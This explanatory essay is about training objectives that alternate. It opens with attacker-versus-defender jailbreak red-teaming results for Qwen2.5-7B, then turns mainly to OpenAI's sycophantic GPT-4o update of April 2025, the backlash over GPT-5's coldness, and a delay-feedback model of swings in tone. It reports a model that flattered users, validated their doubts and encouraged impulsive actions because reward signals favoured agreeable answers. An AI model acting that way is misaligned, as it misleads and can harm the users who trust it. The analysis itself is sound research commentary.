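Paulus and colleagues gave their trained attacker ten attempts per request. It succeeded on 56 per cent of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 11 per cent against the trained defender. Both models had clearly learned something useful, but the comparison does not show how they changed during training.

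The replay experiment comes closer to testing for forgetting, since replay should help most when a defender forgets. But replay also gives the defender extra practice on the hardest attacks, which could help even if it never forgot anything. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the defender trained without replay on attacks it had resisted earlier in the same run.

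## Retuning a deployed assistant after complaints

Training can keep alternating between objectives after a model's release, with people instead of an algorithm deciding when to switch. If users complain that an assistant flatters them, the developer may train the next version to flatter less, then make a later one warmer if users find that version cold. OpenAI's ChatGPT drew both complaints in 2025.

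### The flattering update of April 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI was adjusting the style of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model, every few months. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a January update made GPT-4o use more emoji, and early testers of a March update noticed fewer.

The next update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the following day. It made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

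OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's slightly earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

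A modest change in reward weights can greatly change how often the assistant flatters users. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. If the main signal has 60 per cent, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer 50 per cent of the time, the best policy gives the flattering answer 2 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second.

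If OpenAI's account is right, this was exploitation within a single update and required no alternation between objectives. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared the new reward signal's bias towards agreeable answers.

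### The complaints about GPT-5

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic responses 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

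Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations, reports that some users found GPT-5 stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out how attached people had become to GPT-4o. The complaints may therefore partly reflect the sudden loss of a familiar model, which would make them a poor guide to how warm an assistant should be.

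OpenAI first let people switch back to GPT-4o, as Newswav's *ChatGPT will now compliment you after users rebelled* reports. Later in August, it announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because the model had felt too formal. In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A developer soon complained in a forum thread called *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it hadn't before.

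### What OpenAI changed, and how

Only changes made by training are relevant to the question of alternating objectives. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, and a rollback or a menu of models only selects among existing sets of weights. The table distinguishes these kinds of change. "Instant" is the fast version of each model.

| Date | Release | Change in tone | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
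| 24–25 April 2025 | GPT-4o update | More flattering | Training |
| 27 April 2025 | GPT-4o patch | Less flattering | System prompt |
| 28 April 2025 | GPT-4o rollback | Less flattering | Choice of model |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Less flattering | Training |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o offered again | Old tone available | Choice of model |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 update | Warmer | Not disclosed |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant update | More careful with people in distress | Training |
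| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer | New model |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant update | More conversational | System prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant update | More measured | Probably training |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats | New model |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More personal, fewer emoji | New model |

The February update probably involved training, because OpenAI also applied it to the version that outside developers use, which doesn't depend on ChatGPT's system prompt. The January change was to the prompt, and the February update may simply have compensated for it. Without the last column, the two changes would look like a reversal within three weeks.

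Prompts and model menus can still influence later training. If a friendlier prompt earns more thumbs-up ratings, those ratings may enter the next reward signal. If people who like warmth switch to an older model, the new model's ratings come mostly from other users.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* do not mention warmth in the entries for two later releases in 2026. The August entry for the GPT-5.6 update describes more reliable facts and more focused answers, and the October entry for GPT-6 describes visual and interactive answers.

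### The scores after GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default." An outside commentary, *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, says in its title that the model flatters users ("glazes" is slang for "flatters"). The safety report for that release has no sycophancy score to check this claim against, but it does have a score for *emotional reliance*, the share of test responses that avoid encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

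On that test, where higher is better, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports scores of 0.688 for the August version of GPT-5 Instant, 0.986 for the October version and 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant. The warmer GPT-5.1 model lost about a seventh of the gain made between August and October. Early measurements with real users also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence.

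A newer test simulates whole conversations with difficult users. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) are:

| Model | Emotional reliance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 |

The scores fall, recover and fall again, probably because of noise. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5 Instant* calls that model's declines on this test statistically insignificant, and OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to the June update on emotional reliance.

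Researchers also cannot combine scores from different reports into one series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, lists a score of 0.507 for emotional reliance for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant. The GPT-5.1 report, published two weeks later, lists 0.688 for the same model, so the test or its grading must have changed. Emotional reliance also differs from sycophancy, since an assistant can overpraise an essay without encouraging emotional reliance.

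### How delay alone causes swings

Suppose the ideal tone never changes. Let x(t) be how much more flattering than the ideal release t is, with negative values for a release that is too cold. Preparing a release takes time, so complaints about the current one may arrive after the developer has already fixed the training data for the next. Each correction then answers the error of one release earlier:

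x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−1),

where k is the strength of the correction. Say release 0 is too flattering by 1 and the release before it was ideal. Release 1 then repeats the error, because the developer had no complaints to answer while preparing it.

| Release | k = 0.2 | k = 0.6 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −1.20 |
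| 4 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −1.09 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.23 | −0.06 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.40 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −1.69 |

At k = 0.2, the flattery fades and the assistant never becomes cold. At k = 0.6, release 3 is too cold, and release 4 is even colder because the developer is still responding to complaints that release 2 was too flattering. At k = 1.1, each swing between flattery and coldness is larger than the last.

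If the developer could respond to the current release, each correction would multiply the error by 1 − k. At k = 1.1, the errors would be 1, −0.1 and 0.01, so the problem would be over within two releases. The delay alone therefore causes the growing swings in the last column. Outdated loss figures had a similar effect on MAXRIGHT's choice between two datasets. An adjustable safety weight also lags behind the violations it corrects.

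The eigenvalue test gives the exact boundaries. The next error depends on the last two, so the state is the pair (x(t), x(t−1)), and one release multiplies it by the matrix with rows (1, −k) and (1, 0). The eigenvalues are

(1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2.

For k up to 1/4, the roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the error fades smoothly. Above 1/4, they are complex with size √k, so the error oscillates. The oscillation fades if k is below 1, repeats every six releases if k equals 1, and grows if k is above 1. A longer delay lowers both thresholds. If corrections respond to the error from two releases earlier, oscillation begins at a k of about 0.15 and grows above about 0.62.

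### Whether ChatGPT's tone has cycled

OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an exact earlier state only once in this period, when it reinstalled an old set of weights in April 2025, and a single return is not a cycle. The later changes could be a swing in behaviour, but the evidence also fits a correction followed by small adjustments, or a change in what OpenAI wanted.

GPT-5 looks most like a delayed correction. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in April, then trained its next main model against sycophancy, and users called that model cold. But the GPT-4o version that scored 0.145 was the one in use after the rollback, so OpenAI still had some sycophancy to remove.

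OpenAI's next change also fits the delay rule poorly. Under that rule, a colder release always follows the first one that is too cold, but OpenAI announced a warmer GPT-5 within the month. If that change was only to the system prompt, the next known training update was October's, which discouraged emotional attachment. Without a measure of warmth, we cannot tell whether October's model was colder.

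The demands for more warmth and less flattery may not conflict. OpenAI reported that it had made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic. If that is right, one model can satisfy both demands, and successive updates could converge on it, as training did with the two compatible datasets, instead of swinging indefinitely.

OpenAI also changed the behavior it was aiming for. It revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. The September revision expanded the principles for the default personality, and the October one added guidance against emotional reliance. If the intended behavior becomes more restrained, a less warm release may match it even though it looks like an overcorrection.

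In November 2025 OpenAI also expanded its menu of styles, which included "Friendly" and "Efficient". It had acknowledged in April that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. These settings let people with opposite tastes use the same model, so OpenAI no longer has to change ChatGPT for everyone when some users complain about the default.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing every release on the same prompts with the same graders, scoring warmth and flattery separately. They would need to run each model with and without ChatGPT's system prompt to isolate the effect of training. For warmth, they could repeat Surge AI's double-blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which 490 people held 850 conversations. They would also need OpenAI to disclose each release's intended tone and the date when it finalized the training data and reward weights. The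 date would show which complaints could have influenced the release.

The scores should level off if OpenAI was making an ordinary correction, and follow the stated targets if its aims changed. If the correction was delayed, each change in score should depend on the error one release earlier, and a full cycle should take more than six releases for any k below 1. A tone that reversed with every release would need another explanation, such as overcorrection without delay.

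A fading swing would be hard to confirm even with these data. At k = 0.6, a full swing takes about seven releases and leaves only 16 per cent of the original error. A second swing leaves less than 3 per cent, which ordinary variation in test scores could easily hide. Delay would therefore produce a visible repeated cycle only if OpenAI's corrections were strong enough to put k close to or above 1.
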